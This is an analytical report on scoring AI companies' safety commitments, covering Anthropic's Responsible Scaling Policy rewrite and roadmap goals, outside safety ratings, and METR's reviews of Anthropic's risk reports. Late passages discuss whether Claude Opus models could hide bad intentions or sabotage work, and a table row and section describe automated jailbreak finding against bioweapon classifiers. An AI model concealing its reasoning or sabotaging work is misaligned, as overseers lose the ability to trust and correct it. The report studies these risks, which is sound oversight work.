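Outsiders could dispute whether xAI and OpenAI had followed their frameworks largely because of what the companies had published. xAI had set a numerical limit, and OpenAI had admitted on page 29 of a safety report that its safeguards might appear to fall short. A company with a vaguer framework and a shorter system card could have done the same things without giving anyone grounds for an accusation. A tracker's count of alleged violations is therefore a poor way to compare companies unless it also accounts for how much each company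 discloses and how specific its rules are.

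## Anthropic's safety goals, graded by Anthropic

Outsiders made the accusations in the disputes over xAI, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has also reported its own shortfalls. In October 2024 it listed where it had failed to follow its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since April 2026 it has also announced verdicts on a public list of dated safety goals. It keeps the old wording of those goals online, so readers can compare each verdict with what the company first promised.

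### The 2024 self-review

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required regular tests for dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic replaced it a year later, it reviewed how well it had complied. The version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website lists four shortfalls:

1. The company finished its latest tests three days after the three-month limit. The new policy allowed six months.
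2. It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously, but did not update the policy to match. It considered the new tests better and the old rule ambiguous, and the new policy removed the ambiguity.
3. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic began to track these gaps.
4. Tests in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead, and it changed the policy to acknowledge this.

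Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls had posed "minimal risk" to the safety of its models. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay but harder for the third shortfall, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test means little if the test failed to draw out what the model could do. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but outsiders could not check this because it had documented the gaps in an internal report.

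Doubling the interval to six months was out of proportion to a delay of three days, about 3% of the original three months. Anthropic's reason was that rushing tests makes them worse, which is fair, but a few weeks' grace would have solved that without letting a model improve for twice as long between tests.

Still, outsiders could hardly have found most of these shortfalls from public evidence, so a company that only wanted a clean record would not have disclosed them.

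Anthropic loosened another rule in May 2025, the month it activated a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. A revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a scorer would need to know about it, because security that met the new standard might not have met the old one.

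### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compared the versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable, although a footnote let it relax its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The new policy drops this commitment and turns several of the old requirements, including protection against theft by the most capable governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

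In their place, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals it calls ambitious but achievable. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

Anthropic's main argument for rewriting its policy was that a company that pauses alone falls behind less careful rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also wanted to remove a source of pressure on the company's judgment of itself. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached the next level of danger would have required safeguards that he thought nobody could build in time, and therefore a long pause. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

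One threshold in the old policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the rewritten policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, so it had not relied only on its verdict about the threshold.

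Karnofsky also argued that the old policy assumed a clear line between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping to create weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused on such uncertain evidence would look alarmist and persuade few people.

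Karnofsky's account deserves weight because admitting that its own rules gave it a reason to misjudge its models is embarrassing for Anthropic. But the admission also helps his case for dropping those rules, and it equally supports keeping the thresholds and letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed them. Karnofsky was wary of relying on outside reviewers so soon, since the company had little experience with them and suitable ones were hard to find.

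### Honesty or a loss of pressure

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company would not follow. They also valued the new reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested that it could at least commit a minimum of staff or money to the roadmap.

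Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calling the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which readers can rely on only as far as they trust Anthropic. The new recommendations ask developers for a "strong argument" that their models are safe, and he objected that a company can always convince itself if the stakes are high enough.

Both sides think a company should be honest about what it will do, but they disagree about what the old promise to pause was worth if Anthropic would not have kept it. Mowshowitz thought it was valuable because Anthropic would have had to keep it or admit that it had not. Karnofsky expected such an admission to cause little public alarm and to teach other companies that they could drop their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. Nobody can test this now. Because the rewrite removed the promise,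 outsiders can no longer score whether Anthropic keeps it.

### The goals and Anthropic's verdicts

Outsiders can also score the roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) is an archive of the goals the company has completed, retired or substantially changed. The archive has five headings, but the table has seven rows because one goal, to launch ambitious "moonshot" security projects, led to two more with their own dates. Those two goals date from April 2026 and the others from February.

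| What Anthropic first said it would do | First date | Changes | Anthropic's verdict | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed; it set no new goal | Dates only |
| Choose and begin one to three moonshot security projects, with goals for each | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed "by April 2nd" | Descriptions of two projects |
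| Secure research environment, phase 1: list the components needed and analyse costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" in substance | A short description |
| Build a prototype of "provable inference", which would prove which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | "Broadly achieved", and also achieved "in full" | A short description |
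| Publish ambitious policy proposals for managing the industry's risks globally | 1 July 2026 | None | Fulfilled, as declared on 8 July | The whole document |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution: keep the public text current, check training data against it and test Claude's alignment | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July | Retired on 19 October | The Constitution, system cards and Risk Reports |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as all outside participants in its reward programme combined | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed on 6 October | A summary of 24 comparisons |

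### An early success

The last goal in the table has the best numerical evidence. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic also built an automated system to find them, and compared its results with the outsiders' on eight questions and three generations of the classifiers that screen for help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human participants took weeks or months.

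That is almost certainly a real achievement, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of reaching it. Two parts of the original goal are less well covered. Anthropic set out to test safeguards against both chemical and biological weapons, but its summary mentions only biological ones. It also promised to match what all the participants could find collectively, which is not quite the same as beating the best submission on each question, because hundreds of people may find many different weaknesses that no single submission contains. Anthropic judged that its findings were more substantial in aggregate, but it has so far published only the summary, with a fuller account to follow.

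### The policy document

Anthropic announced on 8 July, a week after the deadline, that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the policy goal. But the company had published the framework by 10 June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on it, so it met the deadline with three weeks to spare.

It is harder to judge whether the framework was what Anthropic had promised. The goal was to manage risks "globally", but Anthropic (2026) says it wrote the framework "primarily with the US federal government in mind". It adds that many of the ideas apply elsewhere and invites other governments to adapt them. The document otherwise fits the goal well. Anthropic had promised requirements that became stricter as risks grew, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes proposals that range from transparency to government power to block dangerous models.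 Most scorers would probably accept that the framework is what Anthropic promised.

### The security projects

The secure research environment was meant to test, on a small scale, how Anthropic would work under extreme security, for example on networks cut off from the internet. The first phase was due on 15 May. Ten days before that, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September, saying it wanted to use the staff and money for more general security improvements. That may well have been the safer choice, since ordinary weaknesses are often the easiest to attack, but it still put the goal four and a half months behind schedule.

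In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and listed the controls it needed, but had not focused on physical security, although the project description included it. "Broadly achieved" therefore seems a fair grade for the whole project. It may even be slightly harsh for the first phase, which required only an inventory and an analysis of costs and timelines. The work also seems to have changed some views at Anthropic, which doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two but by October planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

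The other project is harder to grade because Anthropic renamed it at the end. Anthropic had wanted to sign each output to prove which model weights had produced it, so that it would notice if an attacker had altered a model. The prototype checks outputs from models in regular use, and Anthropic now signs all its internal traffic. The company explained that the original name, "provable inference", suggested a narrower method than it needed. That may be right, but an outsider cannot tell from the description whether the prototype proves which weights produced an output, as originally planned, or only gives good evidence.

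### The Constitution goal

The broadest goal in the archive was to uphold Claude's Constitution, which sets out the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" eighteen days after the due date, and its explanation shows that it had done only some parts of the goal.

Anthropic reported that it had kept the public text up to date, but it had also changed the deadline for updating it. The first version of the goal allowed 90 days from an internal update. From July, the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the new text, which could be much later. Anthropic described this change, which gave it more time, as a clarification.

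Anthropic also reported that it had made interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, an important part of its alignment tests. But it had not challenged its own arguments that Claude was safe as extensively as it had intended. It had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against the Constitution, but had stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that other reviews had missed.

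Stopping a check makes sense if there is nothing for it to find, but a check can also find nothing because it is too weak. This goal covered only problems that Claude itself could detect. To judge whether Anthropic was right to stop, an outsider would need to know whether the process caught faults planted to test it.

Anthropic had "high confidence" in the parts of the alignment testing that did not involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did. By its own account, it delivered on interpretability but fell short on challenging its safety arguments, which was mostly in the high-confidence part. One case is weak evidence about its judgement in general, but if Anthropic attached a percentage to each goal, outsiders could eventually calculate a Brier score.

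The retirement also left the roadmap without a dated goal devoted to alignment, one of its four main areas. In the current version, Anthropic (2026) promises to publish more of its thinking on what such a goal should be. The same page still lists measures for upholding the Constitution among what the company expects to have done by the time AI can automate research, possibly in early 2027.

### How many goals Anthropic met

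Six of the seven goals were due by early December 2026. The jailbreak goal is not due until January, and including it now would bias the score in the company's favor, as happens when forecasts that something will occur "by" a certain date are scored before that date. Two other goals with the same January deadline were still open in October.

Even if a scorer believes everything Anthropic reported, the score for the six depends on the rule.

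| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First wording and first date, with doubtful cases counted as missed | 1 ÷ 6 | 17% |
| First wording and first date, with doubtful cases counted as met | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Latest wording and date, with "broadly achieved" counted as met | 5 ÷ 6 | 83% |
| The same, without the retired goal | 5 ÷ 5 | 100% |

The data retention report, which Anthropic finished three days early, is the only goal that passes every rule. Three others are doubtful. Anthropic said it had launched the moonshot projects "by April 2nd", so they may have been a day late. The policy framework was mainly American, and the inference prototype may not prove what Anthropic originally intended. Judged by their original wording and dates, the secure environment goal was met late and the Constitution goal was incomplete.

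The lowest score is too harsh, because it counts a possible one-day delay as a failure. The highest leaves out the goal on which Anthropic did worst, much as the better-looking emissions figures left out the targets that companies had dropped. The second rule seems the fairest for judging whether Anthropic met its original goals on time, and the third is reasonable for someone who cares more about whether the work got done. With only six goals, changing one verdict moves the score by 17 points.

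None of these percentages accounts for difficulty. The two goals due in April, writing a report and starting some projects, were almost entirely under Anthropic's control, and it was "highly confident" of meeting both. Upholding the Constitution required many teams to keep up new practices, but it counts the same as either of them in the table.

### What an outsider could check

The policy goal is the only one that outsiders can check almost completely, because they can read the document and find out when it appeared. They can also check parts of the Constitution goal, because the text is public and system cards show whether Anthropic used interpretability in its tests. But they can't see whether the public text matches the one used in training, or what the reviews of training data found.

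For the jailbreak goal, Anthropic published figures but not the submissions, the system's attempts or the rules for deciding which of them were better. It has a good reason not to publish working jailbreaks for biological weapons safeguards. But it could give this material to an outside expert and let the expert publish a verdict, as it already does with some of its Risk Reports.

Readers can verify very little about the data retention report and the security projects. The report is internal, and Anthropic redacts parts of the public roadmap to protect its secrets and avoid helping attackers. The unredacted version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. According to Anthropic, staff also have official channels for reporting possible violations of the policy. An outright false verdict is therefore riskier, because many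 people could recognise it. These safeguards are less likely to correct a generous reading of a phrase like "broadly achieved", since the staff who know the work best may also have done it.

### What the archive makes possible

Almost all the criticism of Anthropic's verdicts here relies on material that Anthropic chose to keep public. Its archive includes the May deadline for the secure environment, the first wording of the 90-day rule and the company's admission that it had challenged its safety arguments less than it intended. A separate log lists changes as small as the correction of a mistyped date. Most of the companies that dropped emissions targets gave outsiders much less information.

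Anthropic controls the archive and could alter the old entries, but other people have copies of some of them. Around the time of the rewrite, Mowshowitz wrote down six of the roadmap's goals with their dates. Three of those goals are now in the archive, with the same dates he recorded.

Anthropic could make the archive more useful by marking each part of a goal separately as done, late or dropped. For the Constitution goal, that would have been much clearer than the verdict "retired". Anthropic could also state in advance what evidence it will publish. It came closest to this with the jailbreak goal, where it named its planned comparison before it knew the result.

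### The goals still open

On 19 October Anthropic added two policy goals. The first is to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. The second is to publish a framework by 15 January 2027 for controlling the pace of AI development. Neither deadline had passed by early December, so it is too soon to score either goal.

Anthropic has already published related material. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's own arrangements with evaluators, which could inform the December proposal but are not a policy for governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives what he calls "an early outline" of possible laws on both subjects. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer discussed how companies might measure progress in order to limit it (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities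 for pacing the frontier*).

Anthropic might later cite one of these as fulfilling a goal, as it did with the Advanced AI Framework. Under the December goal, the proposal should cover how evaluators are funded, what access they need and how to protect their independence, so an outsider can check for all three. The January goal is much easier to meet, because Anthropic only has to publish, in time, either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

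## How far outside ratings of AI companies agree

Few customers or investors have time to check a company's goals themselves, but they can use the grades or percentages that several groups publish for each company. Groups that rate the same companies agree fairly well on which do best but much less on how good the best are. These groups also share evidence and staff, so their agreement is less reason to trust the ratings than it would be if they had worked separately.

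### How the ratings are made

The broadest rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as military work, whistleblower protection and outside testing before release. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions, which five of the nine answered.

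Seven outside reviewers, five of them professors, then graded the companies from A+ to F. The indicators fall into six domains, and each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise. Reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

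Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, assessed only what companies' safety frameworks commit them to do. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion gave 51%, so a company with the median score could almost triple it by adopting commitments its competitors had already made.

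That combined score was 75% for governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used words like "severe" but gave no way to measure severity, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken its own rule.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about how they built their main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The index has 100 items, and a company gets one point for each item on which it discloses enough.

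AI Lab Watch rated companies' efforts to prevent catastrophes. It was a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, who also criticised OpenAI's rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. The project no longer seems to be active. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed the project's latest update as 15 September 2025. AI Lab Watch's ratings therefore predate Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause and most of the disputes over safety frameworks.

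None of these ratings mainly measures whether companies keep their promises. The White House study came closest, but it could count only actions that companies had made public.

### The same companies side by side

Eight companies appear in both the safety index and the transparency index. The last column shows the points each company earned on the ten transparency items about a model's risks and the measures against them.

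| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall (out of 4.3) | Its grade for safety frameworks | Its grade for information sharing | Wan and colleagues, total (out of 100) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B+ | 46 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- | 35 | 7 |
| Google | 2.01 | C | B- | 41 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D | 26 | 0 |
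| xAI | 0.65 | D | D | 14 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 32 | 2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | 18 | 1 |

(The transparency paper gives conflicting totals for Anthropic and Meta, so the table uses the ones that fit its averages. Mistral's total is also worked out from those averages.)

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 18 ÷ (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79

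Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0, so 0.79 is fairly strong agreement. Both raters rank Anthropic first and have the same three companies at the top.

DeepSeek accounts for half of the disagreement, and without it the correlation would be 0.93. It releases its model weights and describes how it built its model, so it earned 75% of the points for model information and 44% of those for computing power. OpenAI earned none in either category. But DeepSeek had published no safety framework, and it earned no points for monitoring its model after release. xAI, by contrast, has a safety framework but has made very few disclosures.

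OpenAI and Google swap places for a similar reason. Google disclosed more overall, but OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards. On the ten items on those topics, OpenAI ties with Anthropic and is well ahead of Google, which is close to the safety reviewers' ranking.

A high transparency score can therefore be weak evidence of safety. IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest total in the three editions of the transparency index. This shows that IBM is unusually willing to explain its work, but not that its models are safer than Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute concentrates on companies with the most capable models, so it does not rate IBM.

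Some of the disagreement may also reflect changes at the companies. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, more than a year before the latest safety index went to its reviewers. Between the safety index's last two editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The two raters disagreed more about xAI in late 2025, when it was fourth in the safety index and tied for last in Wan and colleagues' index.

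### Why the levels differ

The raters agree much less about how high a company should score. Anthropic earned 80% in the White House study, 46% for transparency, 34% for its safety framework and 62% of the top mark in the safety index. These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. A company can keep most of its promises to the White House, disclose little about its training data and have a safety framework that falls well short of aviation standards.

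Raters can give very different scores even when they assess the same thing. The institute's reviewers judged safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, and gave Anthropic a B-, about 63% of the top mark. Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. Anthropic rewrote its framework between the two assessments, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, since the institute's reviewers criticised the rewrite for weakening the commitment to pause. The scores more likely differ because Stelling and colleagues used criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field this young.

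Rounding also affects which grades companies get. The safety index's table lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the table rounds down, but the same score appears as a C+ in the text. Rounding every score to the nearest grade would raise Anthropic to a B- and both xAI and DeepSeek to a D-. Only Mistral would then fail, rather than the three companies in the headline finding.

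Comparing scores over time can also be misleading. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues concluded that earlier progress had deteriorated. But they had kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, written 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored below average. Individual cases provide better evidence of decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 model.

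### What happens when companies submit their own answers

Seven companies answered the transparency index's 100 questions themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude. On an average of 13 items per company, the agent found relevant material that people had missed, and on eight it missed material that people had found. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed everything it found.

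Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for the White House study using the same correction. Agreement is probably higher here because the transparency items are more precise and each comes with an example of an acceptable answer.

The researchers then sent every company its scores and gave it a week to respond initially. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 items and gained 9.7 points, which raised the average score from about 31 to 41. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

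A gain of almost a third suggests that ratings based only on public documents can be much too low, either because raters miss evidence or because companies haven't published it. But companies have an incentive to challenge a zero and not to report a point they didn't deserve, so letting them reply will correct more of the errors that lower their scores than of those that raise them.

The researchers published each company's answers next to their verdicts, so readers can count the rejected answers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, begins with 29 questions about training data and computing power. OpenAI answered five and left the other 24 undisclosed. The scorers accepted one of the five answers, which named the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages and explained how website owners can block it.

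Three of the four rejected answers were about how OpenAI processes its data. In one, OpenAI wrote that its process includes "rigorous filtering", and the scorers found no substantive information in that. They were clearly right to reject this answer, since the sample answer for that question lists six steps, including removing duplicates and identifying the language.

The fourth was a closer call, and a more lenient scorer might have given OpenAI the point. Asked how it acquires data, OpenAI said it used public information from the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The scorers replied that the exact methods were unclear. OpenAI's answer plainly covers some of the seven possible methods listed in the question, but it does not say, for instance, whether OpenAI used other models to generate data.

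In all these cases, the scorers judged whether an answer was specific enough. They could not inspect OpenAI's training data to check whether the answer was true.

Requests from raters also led some companies to disclose more. In the White House study, 11 of 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, based on what they had published. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they prevent theft of their weights, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to their own requests. The two studies covered different companies and used different tests, but the later result supports the view that many of the companies that scored zero had protections they had not disclosed.

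However, companies have become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that researchers contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that refused said it was not an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Refusing may spare some companies a low score, since Microsoft and Nvidia declined and received no score. Anthropic and xAI did not submit reports either, but the researchers scored them anyway because of their importance.

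### Shared evidence and shared people

The Future of Life Institute's safety index draws on two of the other ratings. It uses SaferAI's indicators for judging safety frameworks, and it adds more recent work to AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in a company's framework, the institute's reviewers might well have overlooked it too. SaferAI and the institute both ranked Anthropic's framework first, but this agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their assessments were separate.

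The transparency index and the White House study also overlap, since Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both and both award points for what companies disclose. That approach may be a good one, but the two results do not come from unrelated groups.

### The raters' interests

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, rates companies partly on whether they endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which it organised, and whether they answered its survey. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reasonably disagree with the statement and still have good safety practices, so the endorsement indicator partly measures agreement with the institute. The survey indicator is easier to defend as a measure of openness, but it also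 rewards companies for cooperating with the institute.

These indicators probably had little effect on the ranking. They are two of ten in the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. If all ten counted equally, the two would be worth at most 0.14 points:

4.3 × (2 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 6) ≈ 0.14

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, and OpenAI leads Google by 0.27. Almost every company keeps its rank when the scores are recalculated from the published letter grades without the whole domain. The one likely change is that Alibaba would overtake Z.ai, a Chinese developer that currently leads it by 0.01 points and, unlike Alibaba, answered the survey.

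The institute's priorities have a larger effect on how high the grades are. It made preparation for existential risk one of the six domains, while acknowledging that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. No company scored above a D+ in that domain, and without it Anthropic would have an overall B-. The low grades partly reflect the decision to give so much weight to having a plan for controlling very powerful AI, though many people would agree that its developers should have one.

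The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They may have no financial conflicts, but some have taken public positions. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel sided against OpenAI in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. David Krueger started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It also says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

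SaferAI has a different kind of interest, because Stelling and colleagues based their criteria on a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had earlier proposed with others. A company that manages risk sensibly in some other way could score badly. They warn that they score what companies have written down, which may differ from what companies do, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. They published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores to help readers check that judgement.

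The transparency researchers disclose that Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions. They also disclose that Bommasani had helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Companies that signed the code scored 11.2 points higher than those that did not, which could make the code look good, but Wan and colleagues say it was too new to have influenced the scores.

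### The OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* shows how a rater's interest can affect how it describes a single pledge. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that allowed it to restructure under the control of its nonprofit foundation. According to the *Report Card*, the memorandum gave the foundation a year to add one director who did not also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026. The *Report Card* says this met the requirement "but just barely", about six weeks before the deadline, and elsewhere says it happened at the last minute.

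The foundation was 48 days early, counting from the memorandum's date of 27 October, so "just barely" is a poor description. The phrase would better fit OpenAI's parental controls, which arrived one day before their deadline.

The *Report Card* has a better argument that the requirement was not strict enough. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors are now independent of the company's board, so the other nine still have duties to both organizations. The *Report Card* grades this area as meeting "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent", which is a fair criticism of the deal but unrelated to the timing of the appointment.

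The *Report Card*'s publisher appears to be EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations. The *Report Card* describes a May 2026 letter to the attorney general as its publisher's own, and the sentence it quotes from that letter closely matches the summary of the coalition's letter in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition's letter asked the attorney general to revisit the deal, so a finding that OpenAI had complied badly would strengthen the coalition's case. The *Report Card* also says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission first, which suggests that its graders had largely made up their minds beforehand.

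Not For Private Gain (2026), another coalition critical of the restructuring, was more cautious in its review. It noted that much of the relevant information was not public and set out what OpenAI should include in the first annual mission report that the agreements require.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can calculate how closely its seven reviewers agreed. Their published comments show that they sometimes treated missing evidence differently. In the governance domain, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

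The amount of disagreement matters because the gaps between companies are small. Suppose that four reviewers grade a domain and that their grades have a standard deviation of one full letter, or 1.0 points. The standard error of their average is then:

1.0 ÷ √4 = 0.5

Averaging six domains would reduce the error to about 0.2 if the errors in each domain were unrelated, but it would help less if the same reviewers were generous to the same company in every domain. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google might then mean very little. But a reviewer who is equally strict with every company lowers all the scores without changing the ranking. The individual grades would show which kind of disagreement is more common.

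The most useful data to release would be a table of every grade by reviewer, domain and company, with code names for the reviewers. Readers could then calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for missing grades, and see whether removing any one reviewer changes the ranking. Reviewers could also list the weight they gave each indicator, which would help show whether they disagreed about the evidence or about which indicators matter most.

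Code names might not hide the reviewers' identities well, since the institute names all seven and assigns them domains by expertise. Reviewers who expect companies to identify them may also grade less frankly. If so, the institute could publish only the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades for each company in each domain. Readers could then see which differences between companies are too small to trust, without learning which reviewers disagreed.

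## Outside evaluators with access inside the companies

Some AI companies let outside evaluators read internal documents, question staff and test unreleased models, on condition that they keep some of what they learn secret. These evaluators can compare a company's public statements with what it says internally. Readers can't repeat the comparison, so they have to trust the evaluators and the terms they worked under.

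### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The first of these reviews was a trial run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and released the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

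In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. METR had seen the unredacted report, the internal review, samples of test data and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold. It also interviewed staff and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, so part of the evidence rested on Anthropic's private assurances, which METR could not publish.

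Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic thought the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might in theory act on bad motives without any visible reasoning about them. METR considered this unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic also changed the report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. The changes improved the report, but they make the review less useful as a test of Anthropic's unaided judgement, because METR's published verdict applies to a version METR had helped correct.

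METR dealt with this problem in March 2026 by publishing reviews of both the risk report on Opus 4.6 that Anthropic first released on 11 February and the version revised by 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revision, METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

The next review was much harsher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey was too small and coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

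METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. A scorer who checked only whether Anthropic turned out to be right would have given it full marks for a poorly supported judgement. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, but METR's updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

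### What the private version added

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second Risk Report, covering February to July. It raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less sure of it than before.

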